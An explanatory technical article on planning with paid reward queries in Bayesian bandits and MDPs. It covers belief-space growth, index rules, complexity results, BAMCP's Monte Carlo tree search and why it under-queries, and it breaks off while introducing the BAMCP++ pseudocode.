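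With two unknown arms and 40 steps, there are 135,751 possible beliefs, one for each way to choose four counts that add up to 40 or less. In a paid bandit, the agent can't work out from the counts how many pulls it has made, because unqueried pulls leave them unchanged. Counting each belief together with each time at which the agent could hold it gives 1,221,759 states, which a laptop can work through very quickly. The planner doesn't need all of them, because an agent that has stopped querying never starts again and just pulls the arm with the highest mean. It needs to consider only histories in which the agent has queried every pull so far, which brings the number back down to 135,751.

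These are the same beliefs as in an ordinary two-armed bandit. The paid version adds the option to stop querying and commit. In *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, Jacko (2019) describes a specialized program that solved the ordinary version exactly for 60 pulls in about four milliseconds. On a computer with about 32 GB of memory, the program could store the best action for every belief up to a horizon of 1,440 pulls, or find only the best first action for a horizon of 4,440. Jacko concludes that researchers have underestimated the size of the problems they can solve exactly.

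That seems to be true of paid queries too. Krueger and colleagues call dynamic programming "completely prohibitive in practice", and Schulze and Evans cite them when describing the Bayes-optimal policy as hard to compute. But Schulze and Evans could have computed the exact policy for their own bandit, which had only two arms and at most 40 pulls. "Hard to compute" is a much better description of Krueger and colleagues' experiments, one of which used six arms and 10,000 pulls, giving about 2 × 10³⁹ beliefs.

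The number of arms matters far more than the number of pulls:

| Unknown arms | Beliefs within 40 queried pulls |
|---|---|
| 1 | 861 |
| 2 | 135,751 |
| 3 | 9.4 million |
| 5 | 10.3 billion |
| 10 | 4.2 × 10¹⁵ |

Small MDPs have the same difficulty, because each action in each state has its own unknown reward. Schulze and Evans tested their planner for 100 steps on random MDPs with five states and three actions. These have 15 state-action pairs with two reward counts for each, and the 30 counts can take about 2.6 × 10²⁹ different combinations of values within 100 steps. A computer that handled a billion combinations per second would need about eight trillion years. The agent was also uncertain about the transitions, which add 75 more counts, one for each state it might reach from each pair.

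Even so, these beliefs summarize what can happen very compactly. The alternative is to plan over raw histories, the full sequences of actions and observations. *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (Laouar, Ho and Sunberg, 2026) gives the number of histories of length d as (|A| × |O|)^d, for |A| actions and |O| possible observations. In a two-armed paid bandit, only six combinations of action and observation can occur at each step, three for each arm: no query, a query that returns 0, or a query that returns 1. Forty steps therefore give 6⁴⁰, or about 10³¹, histories.

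There are far fewer beliefs than histories because the order of the observations doesn't matter. A 1 followed by a 0 on the same arm leads to the same belief as a 0 followed by a 1. In the random MDPs, three actions, five next states and three reward symbols give 45 possible combinations per step. There are therefore about 10¹⁶⁵ histories of 100 steps, but at most about 10⁸⁰ combinations of reward and transition counts.

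### Why one score per arm is not enough

The table of beliefs grows so fast because it covers every combination of what the agent could know about all the arms. An *index rule* would avoid these combinations by giving each arm a score that depends only on what the agent knows about that arm. The agent then picks the arm with the highest score. In an ordinary bandit with unlimited pulls and discounted rewards, using the *Gittins index* as the score is optimal.

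Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, explain the idea with the Pandora's box problem. The agent faces several closed boxes with unknown prizes, pays a fee for each box it opens, and finally keeps one prize. Suppose a box costs 1 to open and contains 14 or 0 with equal probability. If the agent already has a prize of 12, opening the box gives it a 1/2 chance of gaining 2, so the expected gain equals the fee. The box's index is therefore 12. The best policy is to open the box with the highest index, and to stop when the best prize found so far exceeds all the remaining indices.

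In this version, the agent has to open a box before it can keep the prize, but an agent with paid queries can use an arm without looking at the reward. Suppose the agent may also take the same box unopened, for an average prize of 7. If its best alternative is worth less than 2, it should take the box without looking. If the alternative is worth between 2 and 12, it should pay to look. Above 12, it should leave the box alone. Scully and Terenin explain that the index is no longer optimal because the choice between looking and taking now depends on the other boxes.

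The other options can also change which arm the agent should look at first. In an example by Hay and colleagues, arm 1 is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and arm 2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with equal probability. Arm 3 has a known value. Before choosing an arm, the agent can pay 0.2 per look to learn the exact value of arm 1 or arm 2. If arm 3 is worth 0, looking at arm 1 first has an expected result of 1.05, against 1.0125 for looking at arm 2 first. If arm 3 is worth 1, the figures are 1.1375 and 1.2, so the agent should start with arm 2. An index rule can't produce this reversal because changing arm 3 doesn't affect the scores of arms 1 and 2, so their order stays the same.

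Hay and colleagues' agent makes only one final choice, but the example also applies to paid queries. If the agent pulls these arms 1,000 times and the query cost is 200, it should query arm 1 first when arm 3 gives 0 and arm 2 first when arm 3 gives 1. Choosing the wrong one loses about 37 units of reward in the first case and 63 in the second. Krueger and colleagues cite the same example to show that an index strategy cannot be optimal for paid queries.

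### How hard the problem is in general

Results from complexity theory make another shortcut to the exact plan look unlikely. Fu, Li and Liu (2022), in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, proved that finding the optimal policy is NP-hard when the agent may take a box unopened. A fast method for this problem would therefore give fast methods for many other problems for which nobody has found one. Each box in Pandora's problem has its own fee, so the proof does not necessarily cover bandits in which every query costs the same. But it does show that the problem can be hard without noisy rewards, since opening a box once reveals its prize exactly.

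The optimal policy for these boxes has a fairly simple form. *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2022) showed that the agent needs only two fixed orders for opening boxes, switches from one to the other at most once, and would only ever take one particular box unopened. Finding the right orders is hard, but approximate solutions are much easier. Both papers give methods that come as close to the optimum as desired in polynomial time, and Beyhaghi and Cai prove that a simple class of policies always contains one that earns at least 80% of the optimum.

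For POMDPs, where the agent must infer a hidden state, the results are worse. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that exact planning is *PSPACE-hard*. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving them takes an extremely long time. The result holds even when observations contain no randomness (*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, 2026). The finite-horizon problem is among the hardest in PSPACE (*Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, 2026). Later work extended the hardness to approximate planning with a fixed error, and writing down an optimal policy could take exponential space (*Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, 2022).

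These results cover the worst-case POMDPs, and planning with paid queries may be easier because the hidden part of the state never changes. Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, study problems in which one of several environments is picked at random at the start and the agent never sees which. They call these a tractable subclass of POMDPs, because the agent's uncertainty about the environment cannot keep growing as it can when the hidden state changes. "Tractable" here means that a planner can approximate the best value with limited memory, though doing so could still take far too long.

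### Merging similar beliefs

One way to handle the large number of beliefs is to treat similar ones as identical. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (2022) analyzes this approach for an agent that knows the true MDP is one of a finite list. Arumugam and Singh choose a finite set of representative beliefs such that every belief is within distance δ of one of them. The planner then solves a smaller BAMDP that contains only the representatives.

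The resulting policy loses at most 4δ(H − h)(H − h + 1)² in expected return, where H is the horizon, h is the current step and rewards lie between 0 and 1. For a horizon of 100, the bound at the first step is about 4 million × δ, so guaranteeing a loss below 1 requires a δ of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even with only three MDPs on the list, that means almost three trillion representative beliefs. Because this is a worst-case guarantee, a much coarser set may work well in practice, but we can't tell from the theory when it will.

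Arumugam and Singh also define an *information horizon*, the number of steps after which the agent is certain to know the true MDP, whatever policy it follows. From then on, the planner can use the ordinary solution for that MDP and no longer has to track beliefs. This saves a lot of computation when the information horizon is short.

Paid queries remove that saving when only the rewards are uncertain. The information horizon is defined over all policies, including one that never queries. An agent following that policy never learns about the rewards, so the horizon is infinite even if a single query would reveal the true MDP. Arumugam and Singh suggest considering a smaller class of policies when the worst case is too strict. For paid queries, that class would have to exclude policies that query too little, so the designer would need to know roughly how much querying is worthwhile before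 running the planner.

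## How does Monte Carlo tree search plan with queries?

An agent only needs a good action for its current hyperstate, not a plan for every hyperstate. *Monte Carlo tree search* looks for that action by simulating many possible futures from the current hyperstate, mostly trying actions that have turned out well so far. After the agent acts and observes the result, it updates its belief and searches again from the new hyperstate.

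Guez and colleagues applied this idea to BAMDPs in the *BAMCP* (Bayes-Adaptive Monte Carlo Planning) algorithm. They designed it for ordinary reinforcement learning, where seeing a reward costs nothing. Schulze and Evans later added queries.

### How a search works

BAMCP builds a tree with the current hyperstate at its root. Each node is a history h of what the agent would have done and observed by that point. For every action a at h, the search stores N(h, a), the number of simulations that have tried a there, and Q(h, a), the average return that followed. N(h) is the total number of visits to h.

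In outline, leaving out discounting, the algorithm is:

```
search(s, h):
    repeat until time runs out:
        draw a model M from the current belief
        simulate(s, h, M)
    take the action with the highest Q(h, a)

simulate(s, h, M):
    if no steps are left: return 0
    if h is new:
        add h to the tree
        a = the rollout policy's choice
        draw s' and r from M
        R = r + rollout(s', M)
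    else:
        a = the action with the highest UCT score at h
        draw s' and r from M
        R = r + simulate(s', h + (a, s'), M)
    N(h) += 1;  N(h, a) += 1
    Q(h, a) += (R - Q(h, a)) / N(h, a)
    return R
```

Inside the tree, the search picks the action with the highest score under a rule called *UCT*, which Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed in 2006:

score(h, a) = Q(h, a) + u × √(log N(h) / N(h, a))

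The Q(h, a) term favors actions that have done well. The square root term is a bonus that shrinks as the search tries action a more often and grows slowly while it tries other actions, so the search eventually tries every action again. The constant u sets the size of the bonus. The search first tries any actions it has never tried at h.

UCT treats each node as a small bandit problem with the actions as its arms. The comparison is imperfect because a gambler loses money on a bad arm, while a bad simulated action wastes only computing time. Guez and colleagues acknowledge that a rule designed only to find the best arm would in theory suit planning better, but UCT had already performed very well in many domains.

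When a simulation reaches a history that is not yet in the tree, it adds one node and plays the remaining steps, called the *rollout*, with a simple policy. For this policy, Guez and colleagues used a Q-learner trained on the agent's real experience, and had it choose at random half the time so that it would not rely too heavily on what it already knew. The search then goes back up the path and averages the return R into each Q(h, a). For example, if four simulations have averaged 5 and a fifth returns 6, the average becomes 5.2.

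Schulze and Evans ran 200,000 simulations for each decision. Each simulation adds at most one node, so the resulting tree has at most 200,000 nodes. Even a two-armed bandit with paid queries and ten pulls has about 60 million complete histories, so the search never visits most of them. It uses UCT to choose which ones to explore.

Many histories lead to the same belief. Guez and colleagues tried merging the nodes for such histories and found only a marginal improvement, because UCT already tends to run most of its simulations through one of several equivalent paths.

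### Drawing one model at the root

A simulation must generate next states and rewards. The obvious method is to compute the belief at each node, draw an outcome from it, update the belief by Bayes' rule and continue. Guez and colleagues call this version BA-UCT. Updating takes little computation when two counts describe the belief about an arm, but with more complicated priors a single update can require a long approximate calculation, and BA-UCT needs one at every node of every simulation.

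BAMCP instead draws one complete model M from the current belief at the start of each simulation and uses it throughout. This technique, *root sampling*, comes from POMCP, a 2010 planner for POMDPs. BAMCP does not update the belief inside the tree, which looks like a mistake because an agent should expect more from an arm after seeing a success than after seeing a failure.

For example, suppose an arm succeeds with probability 0.2 or 0.8, and the agent considers the two equally likely. Of 1,000 simulations that pull the arm and observe the reward, about 500 use each value. About 100 of the simulations using 0.2 succeed, as do about 400 of those using 0.8. These 500 simulations all continue to the node for an observed success, where about 80% of them use 0.8, the same proportion that Bayes' rule gives. The next pull from this node therefore succeeds in about 68% of simulations, which is the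 correct probability, even though the search never calculated a posterior.

The general lemma is that, for any policy, BAMCP generates each history with the same probability as BA-UCT, and the models that reach a node h follow the posterior distribution given h. The proof is by induction. The claim is true at the root because the search draws its models from the current belief. Suppose it is true at some node h. A simulation that takes action a there moves to next state s′ with the probability that its model M assigns to s′. The models that reach the new node therefore have probabilities proportional to P(M | h) × P(s′ | s, a, M), which by Bayes' rule is the posterior at that node.

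The proof requires the search to choose actions inside the tree without using M, the model for the current simulation. UCT meets this condition because its scores depend on the results of earlier simulations, not on M. If the search chose an arm more often when M made that arm good, the simulations reaching the next node would include too many favorable models, and the agent would appear to have learned something merely by acting.

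This condition also distinguishes BAMCP from Thompson sampling, which plans for a single randomly drawn model and so never queries. BAMCP draws a new model for every simulation and has to find actions that do well on average over all the models that reach a node. The search is therefore subject to the same uncertainty as the agent, so information can have value in the simulated futures.

The lemma can fail if outcomes inside the tree don't come from M, as happened when *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2024) extended BAMCP to continuous states. There are infinitely many possible next states, so the search keeps a short list of them and often sends a simulation to the least visited one. The models at a node then no longer follow the posterior, so the method goes back to updating beliefs inside the tree.

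### Drawing only the parameters a simulation needs

A complete model of a large MDP contains a probability distribution for every action in every state, but most simulations use only a small part of it. BAMCP therefore uses *lazy sampling*, drawing each parameter only when the simulation first needs it. If parameters depend on each other, it first draws any quantities they share, then draws each parameter given those already drawn.

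The search must keep each sampled parameter fixed for the rest of the simulation. If it drew a new success probability for every pull of an arm with a flat prior, the second pull would succeed half the time even after a success on the first, instead of two thirds of the time. A simulated query would then provide no information about later pulls.

Lazy sampling made BAMCP about 35 times faster in a maze with 264 states. BAMCP's average total reward in that maze was 965, compared with 818 for the next best method. It also came first on the other three standard test problems.

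Guez and colleagues also tested BAMCP on an infinite grid, where drawing a complete model is impossible. Each row and column has a hidden parameter between 0 and 1, and the probability that a cell contains a reward is the product of its row and column parameters. The agent always knows where a move will take it but has to learn where the rewards are, so this was already a planning problem with uncertain rewards, though the agent saw them without making queries. BAMCP collected more reward as its planning time increased, and less when Guez and colleagues swapped its row and column priors.

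### What the convergence theorem promises

Guez and colleagues prove that, as the number of simulations grows, the value BAMCP computes at the root converges in probability to within a small error of the Bayes-optimal value. The error arises because each simulation stops once discounting has made later rewards negligible. Active reinforcement learning has a known horizon, so simulations can run to the end and this error disappears.

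The proof uses the lemma that BAMCP's simulations have the same distribution as BA-UCT's. BA-UCT is ordinary UCT on a known MDP, so Kocsis and Szepesvári's convergence proof for UCT should carry over.

Shah, Xie and Xu (2019) explain in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* that this earlier proof is incomplete. The proof assumes that large errors in a node's average return become exponentially unlikely as visits accumulate, as they do for averages of independent samples. But the returns that reach a node depend on choices further down the tree, which keep changing as the search learns. Shah and colleagues could prove only a slower, polynomial rate. To make the proof valid, they replaced √(log N(h)) in the UCT formula with N(h)^(1/4), which makes the bonus about six times as large at 200,000 visits if the constants stay the same. The search's error then shrinks in proportion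 to 1/√n for n simulations, so halving it takes four times as many simulations.

Shah and colleagues' 2019 proof covers only deterministic transitions. A search with queries always involves chance, even in a bandit, because the planner can't know what reward a query will reveal. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Dam, Maillard and Kaufmann, 2024) proves the same 1/√n rate for random transitions, and *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (Cömer, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) also extends Shah and colleagues' bounds to random transitions. But BAMCP still uses the original logarithmic bonus. It probably converges, as the theorem states, but the complete proofs are for closely related algorithms.

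No version of the theorem gives a useful guarantee for a fixed number of simulations, as Guez and colleagues acknowledge. Orseau and Munos (2024) prove in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* that UCT can take extremely long in the worst case. The bound from Shah and colleagues contains a term proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions at a node. When those values are nearly equal, the bound can be very weak even after many simulations.

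Averaging adds to the delay because Q(h, a) includes the returns from every poor choice that the search tried further down the tree. As Dam and colleagues note, Q(h, a) therefore underestimates the value of acting optimally. The underestimate shrinks only as good choices come to make up most of the average.

The theorem is also of little use in choosing the exploration constant u. Its example of a suitable value is anything above the largest possible discounted return, which would be 60 in the maze. Guez and colleagues used u = 3 in all their standard tests and got similar results with 0.5, 1 and 5. Schulze and Evans tuned u by trying a range of values.

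### Checking BAMCP against an exact answer

In ordinary discounted bandits, the Gittins index gives the optimal choice, so Guez and colleagues could check how often BAMCP found it. They gave the agent a choice between an arm that always gives a reward of 0.5 and an arm that gives a reward of 1 with unknown probability, under a range of Beta(α, β) beliefs and a discount factor of 0.95. For each belief, they ran the search 50 times at each of four simulation budgets and recorded how often it chose correctly.

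A case tests planning when the unknown arm has the lower mean but is still the better choice, because the agent might learn that the arm is good and keep using it. Under Beta(17, 19), for example, the unknown arm has a mean of about 0.472, but its Gittins index is 0.5044. This is just above the known arm's 0.5, so the optimal agent tries the unknown arm. An agent that looks only at the means would choose the known arm.

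BAMCP converged slowly in this case. Guez and colleagues calculated that trying the unknown arm first is worth 10.088 in total and trying the known arm first is worth 10.0836. The search has to detect this difference of 0.0044 between two average returns, when the returns of single simulations vary far more than that.

Choosing wrongly between such close options loses very little reward in an ordinary bandit, so the slow convergence here matters little. But the check is less informative about paid queries, where the Gittins index is no longer optimal and the two versions of an action can be close in value at every step.

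### Adding queries to the search

Schulze and Evans kept BAMCP's overall structure and changed what happens at each action. The models the search samples now include reward probabilities as well as transition probabilities. In a bandit, a model is a list of success probabilities, one for each arm.

At each node, the search stores separate values and counts for (0, a) and (1, a), the versions of action a without and with a query. These lines replace the ones that follow the UCT choice in the original algorithm:

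```
(i, a) = the action with the highest UCT score at h
draw s' and r from M
if i = 1:  R = r - c + simulate(s', h + (1, a, r, s'), M)
if i = 0:  R = r + simulate(s', h + (0, a, null, s'), M)
```

After a query, the simulated reward becomes part of the history, so the tree has a separate branch for each reward the agent might see, and the search can learn to act differently in each. Without a query, the history contains the null reward whatever r was, so the tree branches only on the next state, which in a bandit gives a single branch.

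The search generates the simulated reward r itself, so it adds r to the return whether or not the agent would see it. Adding an unseen reward doesn't give the simulated agent hidden information, because its later choices depend on the history, which doesn't contain that reward. By the lemma, the models at a node are distributed according to the agent's belief there. Over many simulations, the added rewards therefore average out to μ(s, a, b), the expected reward in the BAMDP, without the search having to calculate μ.

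The lemma still holds with queries. A query splits the simulations into branches by reward, and models that make a reward likely become more common in that reward's branch. Without a query, only the next state can change the distribution of models in the branch.

Rollouts never query, because the rollout policy stays fixed during a simulation. Seeing a reward could not change what it does next, so a query would only subtract c from the return. This restriction does no harm with unlimited simulations, since the tree eventually covers every history up to the horizon and rollouts no longer matter. But it has a large effect when the number of simulations is realistic, and Schulze and Evans found that BAMCP queries far too little in practice.

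### One simulation through a two-armed bandit

A bandit with two unknown arms, flat priors, ten pulls and a query cost of c = 0.5 is small enough to solve exactly. The best plan queries one arm on the first pull, keeps using that arm after a reward of 1 and switches to the other after a reward of 0. Its expected return is 5.25, compared with 5 for an agent that never queries.

Suppose the search has run 100 simulations with u = 3 and the root contains these numbers:

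| Action | Visits | Average return Q | Bonus | UCT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, no query | 30 | 5.1 | 1.18 | 6.28 |
| Left, query | 20 | 4.9 | 1.44 | 6.34 |
| Right, no query | 30 | 5.0 | 1.18 | 6.18 |
| Right, query | 20 | 4.7 | 1.44 | 6.14 |

Querying the left arm has a lower average than pulling it without a query, but the search has tried querying it less often, so the larger bonus puts that option ahead. The simulation now draws a success probability for the left arm from the flat prior and gets 0.7. It then draws a reward with that probability and gets a 1, which leads to the node "left, saw a 1".

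Suppose UCT selects the left arm at that node without a query. The simulation uses the same 0.7 and this time draws a reward of 0. The agent would not see this reward, so the new history ends in a null reward. That history isn't in the tree yet, so the search adds it and starts a rollout for the remaining eight pulls. The agent has made no real queries so far, and its Q-learner has no reason to prefer either arm. Suppose the rollout pulls the left arm five times and the right arm three times. The simulation draws a success probability of 0.4 for the right arm when the rollout first pulls it. The eight rewards add up to 5.

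The search then passes the return back up the path. The second pull added 0, so its return is 5. The first pull earned 1 and its query cost 0.5, so the return at the root is 5.5. The average for "left, query" rises from 4.9 to (20 × 4.9 + 5.5)/21, or about 4.93.

If UCT had instead chosen "left, no query" at the root, and every later choice and draw had been the same, the return would have been 6. The average for that action would have moved from 5.1 to about 5.13. In a single simulation, then, a query can look like a pure loss of 0.5. Its benefit comes from the node it leads to, and only after many simulations have passed through that node:

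| After the first pull of the left arm | Left arm's mean | Best arm | Expected reward from nine more pulls of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, saw a 1 | 2/3 | Left | 6 |
| Query, saw a 0 | 1/3 | Right | 4.5 |
| No query | 1/2 | Either | 4.5 |

Once the search has found the best arm at each query node, the nodes' average value is 5.25. Adding 0.5 for the first pull and subtracting 0.5 for the query gives 5.25 for the whole plan, which matches the exact solution. The average return is lower while the search is still trying both arms at both nodes, before it learns to pull the left arm at one node and the right arm at the other.

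The search has to compare this 5.25 with the value of not querying on the first pull. That value is about 5.17, which is higher than 5 because the agent can still query on the second pull. The difference is only 1/12, or about 0.083. Returns from single simulations in this bandit have a standard deviation of about 3, even when the search plays perfectly below the root. After 1,000 simulations of each action, the comparison would still have a standard error of about 0.13.

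As in the Gittins test, the agent loses little by choosing wrongly once between these options. But it faces the same choice on the next pull, again with a difference of 1/12. If it puts off the query three times in a row, it loses 3/12, the whole gain of 0.25. It then has seven pulls left, and a query is no longer worth more than it costs.

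## Why does plain tree search query too little, and how was it repaired?

A query is worth more when more pulls remain, so worthwhile queries should be easier for a search to identify over a long horizon. BAMCP hardly queried even over long horizons. Schulze and Evans tested it on a two-armed bandit whose arms give a reward of 1 with probability 0.2 and 0.8, at a query cost of c = 0.5. The agent knew how many pulls it had, up to 40, and started with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior for each arm. Schulze and Evans ran 200,000 simulations for each decision and averaged the returns over 100 runs.

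An agent that always pulls the better arm and never queries earns 0.8 per pull, or 32 over 40 pulls. An agent that pulls at random earns 20. A real agent has to query to find the better arm, so Schulze and Evans also compared BAMCP with 32 minus the cost of up to three queries, which leaves 30.5. BAMCP's returns were closer to the random agent's 20 than to 30.5.

They also recorded how often BAMCP queried on each pull when the horizon was 30 or 50. A Bayes-optimal agent would always query on the first few pulls in both cases. BAMCP almost never queried when the horizon was 30, and queried with low probability when it was 50. When it did query, it used the answer, so the failure was in deciding whether to query.

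Even one query would have helped a lot. An agent that queries one arm, stays with it after a 1 and switches after a 0 ends up on the better arm with probability 0.8, whichever arm it starts with. It then earns 0.68 per pull on average. Over 30 pulls, its expected return is about 19.7, compared with 15 for pulling at random.

### A query pays only if the agent uses the answer

The agent doesn't know the true probabilities, so it has to use its prior to estimate the query's value. Under Beta(0.5, 0.5), one success raises an arm's mean to 3/4 and one failure lowers it to 1/4. An agent that stays after a success and switches after a failure expects 5/8 on each later pull, which is 1/8 more than without the query. At c = 0.5, the expected gain over four later pulls equals the query's cost. With 30 pulls in total, the expected net gain is about 3.1.

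In a simulation, this gain appears only if the simulated agent later pulls the better arm. If it picks arms at random, it earns 1/2 per pull on average whether or not it has seen a reward, so the query appears to lose 0.5. To break even, the agent must choose the better-looking arm instead of a random one on at least four later pulls.

The tree is too shallow to supply many such choices. Each pull has six possible combinations of action and observation, so 200,000 nodes can cover every history of up to six pulls and some of seven. UCT searches deeper where returns look promising, but rollouts still make up most of a 30-pull simulation. If the rollouts don't use the answer, nearly all of the four good choices have to come from the first five or so pulls after the query, which the tree covers well. The search would have to choose almost perfectly there while it is still learning which choices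 are good.

BAMCP's rollouts ignore the answer to a query. Schulze and Evans give the example of a simulated arm that has produced a large reward ten times out of ten, yet the rollout is still just as likely to pull the other arm. With rewards of 0 and 1, the successful arm would then have a mean of about 0.95 and the other a mean of 0.5, so a random rollout would earn about 0.73 per pull, compared with 0.95 from always pulling the successful arm.

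### Averaging hides the good plan

BAMCP averages returns across simulations, so simulations that choose poor actions after a query lower the query's estimated value. The table below shows the size of this effect for a query on the first of 15 pulls. To keep the numbers simple, each simulation in this example commits to one arm for the remaining 14 pulls.

| After the query | 14 pulls of the better-looking arm | 14 pulls of the other arm | Average if the search tries both equally |
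|---|---|---|---|
| Saw a 1 | 10.5 | 7 | 8.75 |
| Saw a 0 | 7 | 3.5 | 5.25 |
| Average of the two | 8.75 | 5.25 | 7 |

The 14 pulls are worth 7 without a query and 8.75 after one. But a search that has tried both arms equally often also estimates 7 after a query, so the query appears to add a cost and no benefit. The query breaks even only when about 64% of the simulations go to the better-looking arm.

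The low average also slows the learning that would correct it. UCT gives fewer simulations to actions with poor averages, so few simulations reach the nodes after a query, and the search takes longer to find out which arm to pull there. At each of those nodes, the search also tries further queries, which cost another 0.5 each.

The search could instead value a node by its best action rather than the average over all actions tried there. In the example, this would give 8.75 as soon as the search had good estimates for both arms. In *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration*, Painter, Baioumy and colleagues (2024) combine such values with random action selection that favors actions with higher estimates. They prove that the expected loss from the recommended action shrinks exponentially with the number of simulations.

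Painter and colleagues did not test their method on paid queries. Using the best action's value has a drawback too, since an action may have the highest estimate after a few noisy simulations only by chance. BFS3, another planner that uses best-action values, earned an average total reward of 241 in the 264-state maze, against 965 for BAMCP. Guez and colleagues attribute this to BFS3's optimistic bounds, which stay too high until the tree reaches the full depth of the solution. BAMCP's averages start to favor a successful path as soon as one simulation finds it.

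### The vicious circle

The Q-learner that guides BAMCP's rollouts trains on real experience, which includes a reward only when the agent has paid to see it. Schulze and Evans describe the result as a vicious circle. The Q-learner can't learn until the agent queries, the agent doesn't query unless simulated queries lead to higher returns, and simulated queries don't lead to higher returns while the rollouts are random. They conclude from their experiments that this happens in practice.

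Forcing the agent to make a few real queries at the start would only partly solve the problem. Suppose it has queried the left arm and seen a 1. The Q-learner now favors the left arm in every rollout, which raises the simulated returns of queries and non-queries alike. But nothing that happens within a simulation changes how its rollout chooses arms. If a simulated query of the right arm returns a 1, the rollout still favors the left arm, so the search underestimates the value of that next query just as it did the first.

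### The same weakness without queries

Schulze and Evans also ran BAMCP on the Double-Loop, an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, to check whether paid queries were the cause. Two loops of states start and end at the same place. Any action moves the agent along the right loop, and completing it earns a reward of 1. Completing the left loop earns 2, but the agent has to choose the correct action at each state, and a wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent knows the rewards but has to learn where its actions lead.

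BAMCP does very well on the standard version, in which each loop has four states besides the start. Guez and colleagues reported an average total reward of 387.6 over 1,000 steps. Always taking the left loop would earn 400, and always taking the right loop would earn 200.

Schulze and Evans lengthened the loops to as many as ten states each and kept the settings that Guez and colleagues had used, with u = 3 and 10,000 simulations. BAMCP's performance dropped rapidly beyond four states and ended up no better than a simple Q-learner's. This is probably because random rollouts almost never show the benefit of the left loop when it is long. An agent acting at random completes that loop on one attempt in 16 when it has four states, but on only one in 1,024 when it has ten.

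The agent has a reason to explore the end of the left loop even if it expects less reward there than in the right loop, because if the reward turns out to be better, the agent can collect it many times. As with a query, the simulations have to include that long period of repeated use, or exploring will not seem worthwhile.

*Bayes-Adaptive Simulation-based Search with Value Function Approximation*, by Guez, Heess and colleagues, reports a similar failure in a task with an uncertain reward. The agent had to swing up a pendulum and balance it, but balancing was equally likely to earn 1 or −1 per step, and the agent could learn which only by reaching certain positions. A good planner has to simulate making this discovery and then acting on it. BAMCP balanced the pendulum in about 35% of runs.

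Their own method did so in more than 80%. BAMCP stores a separate value for every history, so the number of simulations it needs grows exponentially with search depth. Their method replaces the tree with a learned function that assigns similar values to similar beliefs, so each simulation also improves the estimates for histories it never visited. Part of the gap may have another cause, since BAMCP can't handle continuous positions and speeds and had to divide them into cells.

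### How badly UCT can be misled

UCT can provably neglect a good action for an extremely long time if the action looks bad at first. Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, studied a chain of D steps, at each of which the agent can stop or continue. Stopping at the first step gives a reward of 1 − 1/D (0.9 with ten steps), stopping at the second gives 1 − 2/D, and so on down to 0. Continuing at every step gives 1, so the rewards get steadily worse until the last one, which is the best.

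The proof follows the number of simulations that reach each step. Let m_d be the number that have continued at least d times when the search first finds the reward of 1. All the rewards found so far by continuing a d-th time are at least 1/D lower than the reward for stopping there. UCT therefore continues only if the exploration bonus makes up that difference. With the usual constant, this requires

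√(2 ln m_{d−1} / m_d) ≥ 1/D, and therefore m_{d−1} ≥ exp(m_d / 2D²).

The number of visits at one step is thus at least exponential in the number at the next. Over the whole chain, this number grows backward from the last step as a tower of exponentials.

Orseau and Munos found an oversight in this argument. If m_d is small compared with D², the right-hand side is close to 1, so the numbers don't start to grow. Their corrected proof first shows that the visits at least double with each step back towards the start, assuming that UCT stops when the two scores are tied. After roughly 3 log₂ D + 3 doublings, m_d is large enough for exponential growth to begin. For a chain of 16 steps, their formula gives a minimum of e³² simulations, or about 79 trillion, compared with 65,536 for trying every sequence of 16 choices.

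The bound still grows very fast under other exploration bonuses. Coquelin and Munos also considered a bonus proportional to N(h)^(1/4), the form that Shah and colleagues later used to repair the convergence proof for UCT. With this bonus, the required number of simulations is doubly exponential, and the corrected formula gives at least 2^1024 for a chain of 32 steps. Orseau and Munos prove a similar bound for the search used in the Go program AlphaGo and its successors. *Agent-UCT* (2026) gives an upper bound for a related search. The number of choices at a node before every action has had more than m visits is at most exponential in m, up to constants.

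Coquelin and Munos attribute the failure to UCT's exploration bonus, which is too small to make the UCT score a true upper bound on an action's value. They propose a bonus that grows exponentially with the number of steps left. This rules out the worst failures, but it makes the search try all actions near the start of the tree almost equally for a very long time, even when one is obviously better. Painter and colleagues tested ordinary UCT on the ten-step chain, and it recommended stopping at once for a reward of 0.9.

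None of these papers studies paid queries, so applying their results to BAMCP is an inference. The chain resembles a query because the best first move looks worse at the start and is worthwhile only if later choices are good. But the chain's best reward stays hidden until every choice is right, whereas the value of a query rises gradually as more of the later pulls go to the better arm. The proofs also assume that actions have deterministic outcomes. The results support the explanation that UCT dismisses queries too early, but they don't establish how many simulations a query needs.

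### Two changes to the search

Schulze and Evans changed BAMCP in two ways and called the result BAMCP++. The first change, *delayed tree expansion*, is to run several rollouts from a new node, instead of only one, before UCT starts choosing among the node's actions.

A single rollout is a noisy measure of a node's value. With 15 pulls under the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, the return from pulling arms at random has a standard deviation of about 4, while the best one-query plan gains only 1.25 over never querying. Averaging 16 rollouts reduces the standard deviation to about 1, so UCT is less likely to abandon a query because of a few unlucky returns.

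The second change, *episodic rollouts*, makes the rollouts respond to simulated queries. BAMCP++ still trains a Q-learner on the real rewards the agent has paid to see. At the start of each simulation, it copies this learner and trains the copy on the rewards the simulated agent queries. The copy then chooses the actions in the rollout, and the search discards it when the simulation ends.

With k for the number of rollouts before expansion, the algorithm in outline is:

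```
search(s, h):
    repeat until time runs out:
        draw a model M from the current belief
        q = a copy of the Q-learner trained on real queries
        simulate(s, h, M, q)
    take the action (i, a) with the highest Q(h, i, a)

simulate(s, h, M, q):
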